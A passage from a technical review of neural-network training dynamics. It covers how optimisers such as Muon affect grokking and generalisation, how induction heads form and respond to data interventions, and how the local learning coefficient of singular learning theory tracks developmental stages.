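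The Fourier waves might instead be in a later layer. The embedding gives each of the 97 numbers a vector with 128 entries, so later weights could extract any wave even if those vectors were random. Wang calls his Fourier measure a coarse proxy, and he didn't use ablations to identify the circuit. His results come from one small architecture, and they don't show whether Muon changed the algorithm.

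### First crossing and lasting success

A network can reach 95% test accuracy and then lose it, so the ranking of optimisers depends on whether researchers measure when it first reaches that level or when it stays there. In a comparison with eight seeds, Wang reduced Muon's Newton–Schulz iterations from five to one and dropped the scaling factor. This version first reached 95% at step 1,395 on average, compared with 1,750 for full Muon. But in six of the eight runs its accuracy later fell to lows of 23 to 38%, and it did not stay at 95% until step 3,800. Full Muon kept its accuracy after first reaching 95%.

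The learning rate can also reverse the ranking of optimisers. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW crossed the threshold slightly before Muon (838 steps compared with 881) but took longer to reach lasting success (7,769 steps compared with 6,631). At 0.0003, the single-iteration version was faster than full Muon by both measures.

Even Muon's stability at a learning rate of 0.001 is uncertain. Muon reached lasting success at step 1,856 in the main experiment, but at step 4,744 in a separate set of four runs at the same rate. Wang doesn't explain the difference. Longer runs give accuracy more time to collapse, so figures for lasting success are comparable only between runs of the same length.

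*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) gives a more extreme example with a Muon variant called Go-MUON. A run counts as successful from the first of five consecutive tests with at least 99% accuracy. On addition modulo 107, Go-MUON succeeded after 220 updates and ordinary Muon after 4,520, about 20 times as many. But the Go-MUON run later fell below 99% and didn't return until update 4,480, which removes almost all of its lead. On addition modulo 103, Go-MUON needed an eighth as many updates as Muon. The paper reports only one seed for each modulus.

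### Losing a preference for simple solutions

Orthogonalisation also changes the order in which a network learns. Dragutinović and colleagues study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that has no momentum and finds the singular values exactly. They compare it with ordinary gradient descent in a two-layer linear network, where the relation between inputs and outputs splits into components of different strengths.

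From small initial weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the components one at a time, strongest first. The time to learn a component of strength s is proportional to 1/s. Spectral gradient descent learns all of them at the same rate, in a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weaker ones first. With strengths of 4 and 1, ordinary gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker component as the stronger one, while spectral gradient descent takes half as long. Ordinary gradient descent therefore passes through simple solutions on the way to complex ones, a form of simplicity bias that spectral gradient descent lacks.

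The choice of optimiser can affect how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. In one task, seven input sources each had their own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to send each number's fixed output vector to one of seven destinations. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. Networks trained with SGD and with spectral gradient descent both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network was right on the other 35. Its shared layer used about four directions, matching the four numbers, while the spectral network's used many more.

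Muon itself showed a similar weakness in an experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues. They trained a two-layer transformer with SGD and another with Muon to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. They then tested both on steps of −2, which produce sequences such as 1, 7, 5, 3. The SGD network predicted these almost as well as steps of 2, but the Muon network did poorly. The SGD network relied more on one attention head than the other, while the Muon network used its two heads more equally.

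Simplicity bias can also be harmful. In one experiment, images of handwritten digits included an added pixel whose position gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, the networks trained with Muon did better, because those trained with SGD learned the pixel first.

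These are small, artificial tasks that hide part of the data. Networks trained with Muon can learn shared structure in other cases, since Wang's Muon networks generalised to sums they hadn't seen. The main comparison is with SGD, so we can't infer from these results how Muon would compare with AdamW. But they show that the optimiser can affect how a network generalises even when training data and training accuracy are the same.

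### Rare facts and transferable features

Learning weak patterns quickly can help language models, because many facts appear only rarely in text and frequent facts dominate the gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Adam and Muon both learned frequent facts well, but Muon learned rare ones better.

They also applied Muon to different parts of a language model with 160 million parameters and trained the rest with Adam. After 10,000 steps, the validation losses were:

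| Parts trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Attention weights that choose where to read | 3.893 |
| Attention weights that determine what to copy | 3.764 |
| Copying weights and MLPs | 3.586 |
| All attention weights and MLPs | 3.565 |

Muon gave 94% of its full benefit when used only on the copying weights and MLPs, where earlier research had found that models store facts. The benefit was much smaller for the weights that choose where to read, which an induction head uses for matching. The experiment measured loss, so it doesn't show whether Muon changes how induction heads form.

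In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared image and language models trained with either Muon or Adam. The Muon-trained models performed better on corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks. Their internal representations had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread information more evenly over more directions.

This result may be consistent with the finding that Muon misses shared structure, because the two studies used different tests. Ruan and colleagues gave each model further training on the new task, or trained a new classifier on its features, while Dragutinović and colleagues tested unseen combinations without further training. A larger set of features could help with adaptation even if the network hasn't learned what its training examples have in common.

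### Depth, activation and the gap between architectures

Architectures often need different training settings, which makes them hard to compare fairly. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97, varying the depth, activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer), architecture and weight decay. They measured the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 99% test accuracy.

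In one study, the transformer's delay at first seemed to be 2.18 times as long as the MLP's. After the researchers corrected the settings, the ratio fell to 1.11, and they attribute most of the original gap to optimisation and regularisation. But when they chose the best weight decay for each architecture, the ratio rose to 1.90, which they treat as their definitive result.

They attribute this rise to a poor earlier choice of weight decay for the transformer. But the transformer's average delay over five runs was 50,800 steps both times. The ratio rose because the MLP's delay fell from 45,600 steps to 26,800. The transformer's delay also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, so the true ratio could be close to 1. Because the transformers used AdamW and the MLPs used SGD, none of these ratios isolates the effect of architecture.

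The best activation function depended on the other settings. With one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay, four-layer MLPs grokked in none of five runs with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but in two of five with ReLU. With another combination, the networks grokked in every run with either function, and the delay with GELU was less than a quarter of the delay with ReLU.

This also weakens the paper's conclusion about depth. Manir and Rupa argue that deeper networks need stabilising features, such as connections that add a layer's input back to its output. They base this on plain four-layer MLPs, which failed, and eight-layer networks with these features, which succeeded in three of five runs. But the four-layer GELU networks that succeeded every time were also plain MLPs, so depth alone can't explain the failures.

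Manir and Rupa also examined the embedding of one trained network of each type. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the Fourier content in the transformer, 74.7% in the GELU network and 75.6% in the ReLU network. The ReLU network's delay was three times as long as the GELU network's, so the activation function appears to have changed how fast the networks learned but not how concentrated their embeddings became. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention made the transformer's embedding more concentrated. The optimiser is another possible cause, since Wang found different concentrations when he changed only the optimiser.

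The two architectures may also use different algorithms. The MLPs add the two embeddings before the first layer, so they can use only the embeddings' sum, as the pizza algorithm does. Manir and Rupa didn't test for clock or pizza circuits.

### Testing the claim about optimisers

Pascanu and colleagues support their argument with a small experiment on forgetting. They trained an MLP on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for another. In each of ten trials, all three optimisers started from the same initial weights. The networks trained with Shampoo retained more of their performance on the earlier tasks, and their representations had a lower effective rank.

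Here the representation changes along with the behaviour, although the researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method. Effective rank also isn't a general measure of quality, because a lower rank accompanied less forgetting with Shampoo, while a higher rank accompanied better transfer with Muon.

The experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues support the position more strongly, because their networks fitted the same training data equally well but gave different answers to new combinations. In modular addition, the optimiser affects speed, and some evidence suggests that it also affects representation. Only the architecture experiments have changed whether networks learn the clock or the pizza algorithm.

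Pascanu and colleagues also claim that the optimiser limits which functions a network can learn in practice. This claim is harder to test with runs of limited length. At the lowest learning rate, Wang's scaling-only version generalised in one of four runs, but the other three might have generalised with more training.

Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that a change to the optimiser can sometimes be rewritten as a change to the model. For example, one method encourages sparse weights by replacing each weight θ with φ|φ|, where φ is the number that training adjusts. With small SGD steps, this has the same effect as keeping θ and multiplying its gradient by 4|θ|. For the same gradient, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small. The preference for sparse weights can therefore be described as part of the architecture or part of the optimiser.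 They say the practical advantage of putting it in the optimiser is that trainers can still use it when they adapt a large pretrained model whose architecture they can't change.

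## Intervening on the induction circuit and its data

Researchers studying modular addition changed the optimiser or the architecture and then examined the finished circuit. Those studying induction heads have more often changed the training data, or supplied part of the circuit in advance and watched the rest form.

### Clamping part of the circuit

*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* introduced a method called clamping, in which researchers fix some of a network's activations at chosen values throughout training and let gradient descent learn everything else. If the rest of the circuit then forms much sooner, the lack of the part they supplied had been delaying it.

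In their task, the network receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. It has to output the third image's label. The researchers assign labels at random in every sequence, so the network can't store the answers in its weights. The standard dataset has 50 classes with one image each and 5 labels, which makes 78,400 different training sequences. The network is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained with Adam.

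Accuracy was first stuck at about 50%. The network had learned to choose from the two labels in the sequence instead of all five, but it could not yet tell which one belonged to the third image. The loss then fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%, as second-layer heads began to attend to the right label. The network also did well on 100 classes it had never seen and on new pairs of labels, so it had learned a general rule.

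Supplying part of a circuit by copying in finished weights from another network gave misleading results, because networks with different random seeds store the same information along different directions in the residual stream. A second layer learned much faster when its first layer came from a network with the same seed than from one with a different seed. Clamping activations avoids most of this problem. For example, researchers can set a head's attention to 1 on the right label and 0 elsewhere, whatever its weights are.

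### Three parts that depend on one another

A toy model shows why parts that would each learn smoothly alone can produce a sudden drop in loss when they learn together. In its simplest version, the output is xyz, the product of three adjustable numbers, and the loss is ½(1 − xyz)². Gradient descent pushes x upwards in proportion to (1 − xyz) × yz. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this push is only about 0.01, because changing x barely changes the product while y and z are small. In gradient flow, the product takes about 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. If we clamp y and z at 1, the initial push on x is 0.9, and the product reaches 0.73 by time 1.2 without a plateau.

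The researchers looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like x does when y and z are clamped. They used a network with one active head in the second layer and supplied different parts of its computation:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a phase change |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same shape |
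| All of the previous-token head's work | Matching and copying | Phase change under 40% as long |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change about a quarter as long |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. Earlier explanations of the phase change focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. Copying is simple in that it has no interacting parts of its own, but the network still has to learn it, and supplying it shortened the phase change considerably.

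Clamping only the previous-token attention pattern barely moved the phase change, because the network still had to learn to write the previous token's information into the residual stream. Smeared keys, the architectural change that Olsson and colleagues tested, provide the previous token's key directly. That may be why smeared keys made the phase change happen earlier.

Progress measures would not have revealed the difference between copying and the other subcircuits. When the researchers inserted perfect matching into each checkpoint from an ordinary run, the loss still fell abruptly over the run. In ordinary training, copying has to develop alongside matching, so it doesn't show the smooth curve seen when the network learns copying alone.

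The toy model doesn't fully explain the plateau. The real network plateaued even when trained with Adam, which should remove much of the delay in the xyz example, so gradient noise may also contribute.

### Classes, labels and the length of the wait

Increasing the number of image classes or labels delayed the phase change. Clamping shows that the two delays have different causes: with more classes, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't, while with more labels, copying took much longer but matching didn't. When the researchers supplied only the previous-token head, both changes slowed the remaining learning, so that experiment alone couldn't distinguish the two causes.

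*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measures the combined effect on a similar task, in which the network has to recall the partner of an item from a list of pairs. The length of the plateau follows this formula closely (R² = 0.982):

plateau = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary lengthens the plateau by about 73%, and doubling the number of pairs makes it nearly five times as long. The exponent for pairs is close to the 2 in the theorem on induction-head timing, although the theorem relies on exact average gradients.

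*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* tentatively suggests that a large vocabulary might make copying harder for language models and delay the formation of induction heads. Developers often prefer a large vocabulary because it fits more text into each context. A task with five labels can't show how large this effect would be in a language model, which also trains on common tokens far more often than rare ones.

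### Spare heads

All eight heads in the second layer of the full network showed some induction behaviour. Deleting the strongest one after training lowered accuracy by about 1%, and deleting any one of the others barely lowered it. These small losses don't show that the other seven heads are useless, because several heads performed well when the researchers switched off the rest of the second layer. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well without it.

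The researchers then retrained the network eight times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer throughout training. All eight networks learned the task, but later than the full network did. So the extra heads weren't necessary for the circuit to form, though they helped it form sooner.

The head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the first to emerge in the full network, which suggests that the initial weights gave it an advantage. The order of the others changed, however, and the second head to emerge was the third slowest when trained alone, so the first head may have helped it. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and the second-layer heads used overlapping combinations of them instead of pairing with them one-to-one.

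Because of this redundancy, deleting a head from the finished network may change nothing, even if the head contributes to the circuit and sped up its formation.

### Answers from the context or from the weights

The labelling task forces the network to use the context. Most training data also allow in-weights learning, where the network stores in its weights which answer goes with each item and can ignore the earlier examples.

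In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) identified features of the data that favour using the context. One is burstiness, where an item appears several times close together and then not for a long while, like a character's name in a novel. Two others are a large number of rare classes, and labels whose meaning changes from one sequence to another. These features either make the context more informative or make stored answers less reliable. The last two also fit Musat and colleagues' formula for competing circuits, because they supply queries that memorisation gets wrong.

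In many of these experiments, a network learned one strategy or the other. Both could coexist when the class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural language. Architecture also mattered, since the same data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Reddy (2023) used progress measures to track the circuit behind the choice between strategies in a similar classification task, so that work shows which internal changes accompany in-context learning but doesn't intervene on them.

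In-context learning can also disappear after it has formed. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data where in-context learning and in-weights learning both gave the right answer. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to in-weights learning while the training loss kept falling. The pattern held for several model sizes and datasets. A developer who stops at a fixed loss, or who trains a small model for a very long time to save on inference costs, could therefore end up with a model that uses a different strategy than it did at an earlier checkpoint.

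This is the reverse of grokking in modular addition, where a general circuit replaces memorised answers. Singh and colleagues also suggest that an L2 penalty on the weights may help in-context learning persist. This would follow from the circuit-efficiency argument if the in-context circuit needed smaller weights than the stored answers. That is plausible with many classes, since each stored class adds to the weight norm while the matching rule stays the same. A direct test would have to measure the norms of both the in-context circuit and the stored answers.

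Competition alone doesn't explain why the strategy that eventually loses appears at all. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the strategies also cooperate. In its experiments, a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning. The network then relies on stored associations but still needs the right label to appear in the context. The two strategies share parts of the circuit, so learning one can help the other form. A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning by combining this cooperation with a long-run bias toward the hybrid.

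Based on the model, the researchers also tried making the image in the context identical to the query image, instead of a different example of the same class. This removed the preference for the hybrid, and in-context learning persisted. So changing the data can determine whether the circuit lasts as well as whether it forms.

### Tracing a head to its training text

Natural text doesn't come with a setting for burstiness, so researchers need another way to find out which parts of it build an induction head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, score each training sample by how much extra weight on it would strengthen a chosen head:

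influence = −(gradient of the sample's loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

The head's score measures how strongly it promotes the right token in repeated random sequences. The matrix H describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse H⁻¹ adjusts for directions in which the weights move easily. The calculation uses only the head's own weights, so it leaves out any help a sample gives by improving a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

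The formula gives only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining. They used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and focused on the steps when induction heads form. For the smallest model, they scored about a million samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. Masking the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Masking or duplicating randomly chosen samples had almost no effect.

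Many of the top samples were repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, computer code and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Data filters often aim to remove such text, but it trains a model heavily in copying. The researchers also asked a language model to describe the patterns and write programs that generate more of them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16% at the end of the training interval. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than patterns found with the larger model itself.

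The influential samples were spread evenly through training, with no concentration just before the heads abruptly appeared. To check this, Chen and colleagues replaced the samples used in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from early, middle and late intervals. Samples from every interval worked better than random replacements. Induction scores also kept rising when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in the window.

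The 95% result is less surprising given the large batches. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per step, so about 51 remain after masking, and these still contain plenty of repeated phrases. According to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, cutting the batch size to a twentieth would roughly triple the number of steps before induction heads form but require only 15% as many tokens.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the circuit builds up steadily and appears once training has accumulated enough signal. The clamping experiments suggest a more specific explanation, in which steady training on ordinary text can produce a sudden change because the subcircuits become useful to one another only after each has partly developed. On this explanation, deletion and duplication change how quickly the circuit forms, which fits the finding that the altered models eventually reached similar induction scores.

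### Training without a reward for copying

Masking the most influential tenth of samples leaves many repeated phrases in the rest. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed more of the training signal for copying. Their method, Hapax, drops a token from the loss if the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already occurred in the context. The model still receives the repeated text as input, but it isn't trained to predict it. This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss for a 1-billion-parameter model.

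In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention on the right token in repeated random sequences. In the Hapax model, only one did, and it developed gradually. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model completed 93.7% of the random repetitions correctly, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A model with the same number of tokens excluded at random completed 93.5%, so the number of excluded tokens doesn't explain the difference.

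The Hapax model could still learn from examples when the answer wasn't available to copy, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other countries with theirs. Across 34 tasks of this general kind, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's successes came from answers that appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

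Chen and colleagues also report that when they changed the data to strengthen or weaken induction heads, in-context learning rose or fell accordingly. They treat this as causal evidence for a link between the two. But like Olsson and colleagues, they measured in-context learning as the fall in loss from early to late tokens. Şahin and colleagues found that the abrupt improvement in this kind of measure disappears if one counts only tokens that can't be predicted by copying. The data interventions therefore support a link between induction heads and copying from context, but provide little evidence about other kinds of in-context learning. Repetitive text could also strengthen induction heads and improve measured in-context learning separately, and Chen and colleagues accept that such hidden causes remain possible.

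The Hapax model's remaining heads also show some effect of initialisation. At step 5,000, the output of an early layer in the ordinary model carried previous-token information. When Şahin and colleagues inserted this output into the untrained network, the highest matching score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three strongest matching heads in the finished Hapax model were among those whose scores rose. Random weights may therefore favour certain heads before any training, though the effect is small and the main comparison used one seed.

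### Patterning

Chen and colleagues started from a head and looked for the training text that produced it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) pose the more general problem of finding the change in training data that would produce a desired change inside a network.

They first need to measure how each part of the network responds to data. Imagine many copies of a trained network with slightly different weights, where copies with a lower loss are more probable. For one attention head, let φ be the rise in average loss when only that head's weights vary. The average of φ over the copies indicates how much freedom the loss allows the head. A susceptibility, χ, is the rate at which this average changes when a particular token in its context gets slightly more weight in the training data:

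χ = −Cov(φ, the token's loss − the average loss)

The covariance is positive if copies with high φ tend to do badly on that token. Giving the token more weight makes those copies less probable, so the average of φ falls, which is why the formula has a minus sign. Researchers can therefore estimate susceptibilities from samples around one trained network, without retraining it for every token.

Arranging the values in a table, with a row for each head and a column for each token, gives a matrix χ. For small changes in the data:

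change in the heads' measurements = χ × change in the token weights

To plan an intervention, Wang and Murfet start with the change they want in the heads' measurements and solve for the change in the data that would produce it. Suppose each unit of extra weight on one group of tokens changes only the first head's measurement, by 2, and each unit on another group changes only the second head's, by 0.5. To change the second measurement by 1 and leave the first alone, we add two units of weight to the second group and none to the first. A real matrix has far more tokens than heads, so many changes in the data would have the same effect. The pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the ordinary matrix inverse, gives the smallest of them.

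The same matrix splits into independent modes, each of which pairs a pattern across tokens with a pattern across heads. In a two-layer attention-only language model with 3 million parameters, the second-strongest mode paired repeated phrases with the induction circuit. So the theory recommends a simple intervention, which is to change the weight of the tokens that score strongly on this mode. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four weights:

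| Weight on the strongest induction tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads almost entirely failed to form |
| 1 (ordinary training) | One induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Heads formed earlier and matched more strongly |
| 4 | Heads formed earlier and matched more strongly, and there were often three |

Previous-token heads changed in the same direction. Removing the induction tokens also affected how heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention wasn't perfectly selective.

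The result confirms the prediction, but it doesn't show that making the prediction requires susceptibilities. Hapax used a rule about repeated pairs of tokens to suppress the same circuit in a much larger model. The four weightings also lack a control that changes the weight of random tokens. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities on a model that already had induction heads, so their method needs an example of the circuit before it can promote or suppress that circuit.

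A second experiment changed the training data in a way that would be harder to arrive at by intuition. Transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, from data in which counting opening and closing brackets gave the same answers. Some networks learned to count and others learned the nesting rule. The researchers used susceptibilities to find strings that both rules classify identically but that make one rule more complex for a network to implement, in a sense defined by the geometry of the loss. When they added strings that made the nesting rule more complex, all 100 retrained networks learned to count. Adding strings that made counting more complex raised average accuracy from 31% to 50% on cases where the two rules give different answers.

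The second change worked because the added strings made the nesting rule simpler, not because they made counting more complex, as expected. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory of very small changes. The theory also relies on the unconfirmed hypothesis that ordinary training finds the solutions that are most probable in the theory's statistical model.

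### Established causes and the missing optimiser tests

Strong evidence now shows that training data can cause the induction circuit to form or prevent it from forming. Three groups changed how much practice language models got at copying, in models from 3 million to 1 billion parameters, and induction heads changed in the predicted direction each time. Two of the three groups included random controls. Experiments by Olsson, Aoyama, Musat and their colleagues show that architecture, batch size, context length and initialisation also affect the circuit's formation.

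The Fourier circuit that Nanda and colleagues studied seemed to need weight decay to form. The evidence on weight decay and in-context learning is about whether in-context learning lasts, so it doesn't establish whether induction heads also need weight decay to form.

Little work has tested how the choice of optimiser affects the induction circuit. The clamping experiments all used Adam, and the data interventions on Pythia models kept the published training settings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured only loss in their Muon experiment. One reason to expect an effect is that the plateau depends on several weak signals growing together, and SGD, Adam and Muon treat weak signals very differently. The labelling task would be a practical way to test this, since a standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Repeating the clamps with each optimiser would show whether it changes how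 quickly matching, copying or the previous-token head develops.

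## Measuring development from the geometry of the loss

The experiments on induction heads started from a circuit that researchers had already described. Researchers in developmental interpretability instead start by measuring the shape of the loss around successive checkpoints. They use these measurements to divide the training run into stages, then examine the network to find out what formed in each. Wang and Murfet's patterning experiments use the same mathematics to plan changes to the training data.

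That mathematics is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the theory's measure of complexity so that researchers can estimate it for a particular set of weights. This measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution.

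### Counting the weights with low loss

Suppose a network has reached a minimum of the loss. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly as:

V(ε) ∝ ε^LLC

When the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights keep more freedom even under a strict tolerance. The LLC is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

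With one weight w between −1 and 1 and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, w can range between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

A loss of (xy)² arises when a signal passes through two weights in sequence and the right output is zero. The loss is zero if either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the share of settings with a loss below ε is √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The power of ε is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes the share shrink slightly more slowly as ε falls.

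| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.01 | Share below 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 32% | 10% | 1/4 |
| (xy)² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2, with a logarithm |

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses w² and (xy)² as test cases for estimation methods because their exact values are known.

Contributions to the local learning coefficient (LLC) from independent weights add up. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the LLC is d/2, its largest value for a minimum of this kind. An unused weight contributes nothing. The LLC therefore resembles a count of the parameters that the data determine, in which directions count for less if the loss rises more slowly than quadratically near the minimum.

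The LLC measures how fast a valley in the loss narrows as ε shrinks, not how steep the loss is. The valley of 100w² is a tenth as wide as that of w², but both narrow at the same rate, so both have an LLC of 1/2. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that researchers usually use to describe curvature, can't distinguish some losses that have different LLCs. At the origin it is zero for both x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴, although their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

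### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start at a checkpoint and let the weights wander nearby. Each step combines a small move down the loss gradient, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. After enough steps, it should visit a weight setting w with a probability proportional to:

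exp(−nβ × loss at w − (γ/2) × squared distance from the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets how strongly the loss influences the walk, and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is:

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

A simple case with nβ = 82 and no pull shows why this works. For a loss of w², the visited points follow a bell curve with an average loss of 1/(2 × 82), or about 0.0061, and multiplying by 82 gives an estimate of 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4 × 82), so the estimate is 1/4. For 100w², the walk stays closer to the minimum than for w², but the average loss is the same, so the estimate is still 1/2.

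### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory also offers a reason why learning might favour simple solutions. Bayesian learning starts with a prior probability for every weight setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting fits the data. The result is the posterior. Watanabe showed that, for many examples, the posterior probability of a region around a solution depends mainly on its free energy:

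free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × ln n

A region with lower free energy has a higher probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 60. With 8,000 examples, their free energies are about 890 and 939, so the simple solution has nearly all the probability. With 10,000 examples, they are about 1,092 and 1,053, so the complex solution does. The switch happens at about 9,100 examples. A small change in the amount of data can therefore cause an abrupt change in the solution.

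This account is an alternative to weight decay as an explanation of simplicity, and it needs no penalty on the weights. Simple solutions are more probable because they occupy more of the weight space. The circuit-efficiency argument ranks solutions by weight norm instead, and the two rankings can differ. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged but usually changes the norm. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables like this one don't affect the LLC.

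The evidence from modular addition is mixed. A preference for low LLC is compatible with the networks of Singh and colleagues, which generalised without weight decay while their norm rose. But it doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues found no Fourier circuit at λ = 0, unless rounding errors stopped the learning early. It also doesn't explain why Fourier structure would need a minimum weight decay, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proposes.

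### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether changes in the LLC line up with changes inside a network. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text and estimated its LLC at successive checkpoints. They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. Only then did they look for changes in the model:

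| Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use position information |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The parts of the induction circuit began to develop before the stages associated with them. Between steps 900 and 6,500, some first-layer heads attended more to the previous token, and the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream. The induction circuit was not yet visible in attention patterns or outputs.

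This order differs from the one in the theorem on induction-head timing, where previous-token attention forms last. The tasks may explain the difference. In the theorem's task, information about the previous token is useful only for induction, but in ordinary text it also helps predict common phrases, which would favor developing previous-token heads earlier.

The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the previous-token heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may have caused the fall, but they do not identify how the model became simpler.

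They saw larger falls in a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters. Each input sequence contained pairs of x, a list of numbers, and y, a single number, related by a hidden linear rule. The model had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed with every sequence, so the model had to work it out from the context. It learned to do this between training steps 1,000 and 40,000.

From step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell as many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The model's output then depended on only a few directions in the residual stream, so many other weights no longer affected it. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall. Meanwhile, performance kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. A solution that is simpler, as measured by the LLC, can therefore be more specialised to its training data.

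Falls in the LLC are hard to explain with the theory. In the usual example of a Bayesian transition, the LLC rises as the loss falls, as in the calculation with 9,100 examples. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, so the formula allows it, but Hoogland and colleagues describe a full theoretical account of these falls as an open problem.

### Sorting lists with and without weight decay

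*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) directly tests whether simplification needs weight decay. The network has one layer and two attention heads. It reads ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order and writes them out in increasing order. At each step, it attends to the smallest number in the list larger than the one it just wrote, and copies that number.

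At first, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the range between them, so that each number was copied mainly by one head. The LLC fell during this change, which the researchers call vocabulary-splitting.

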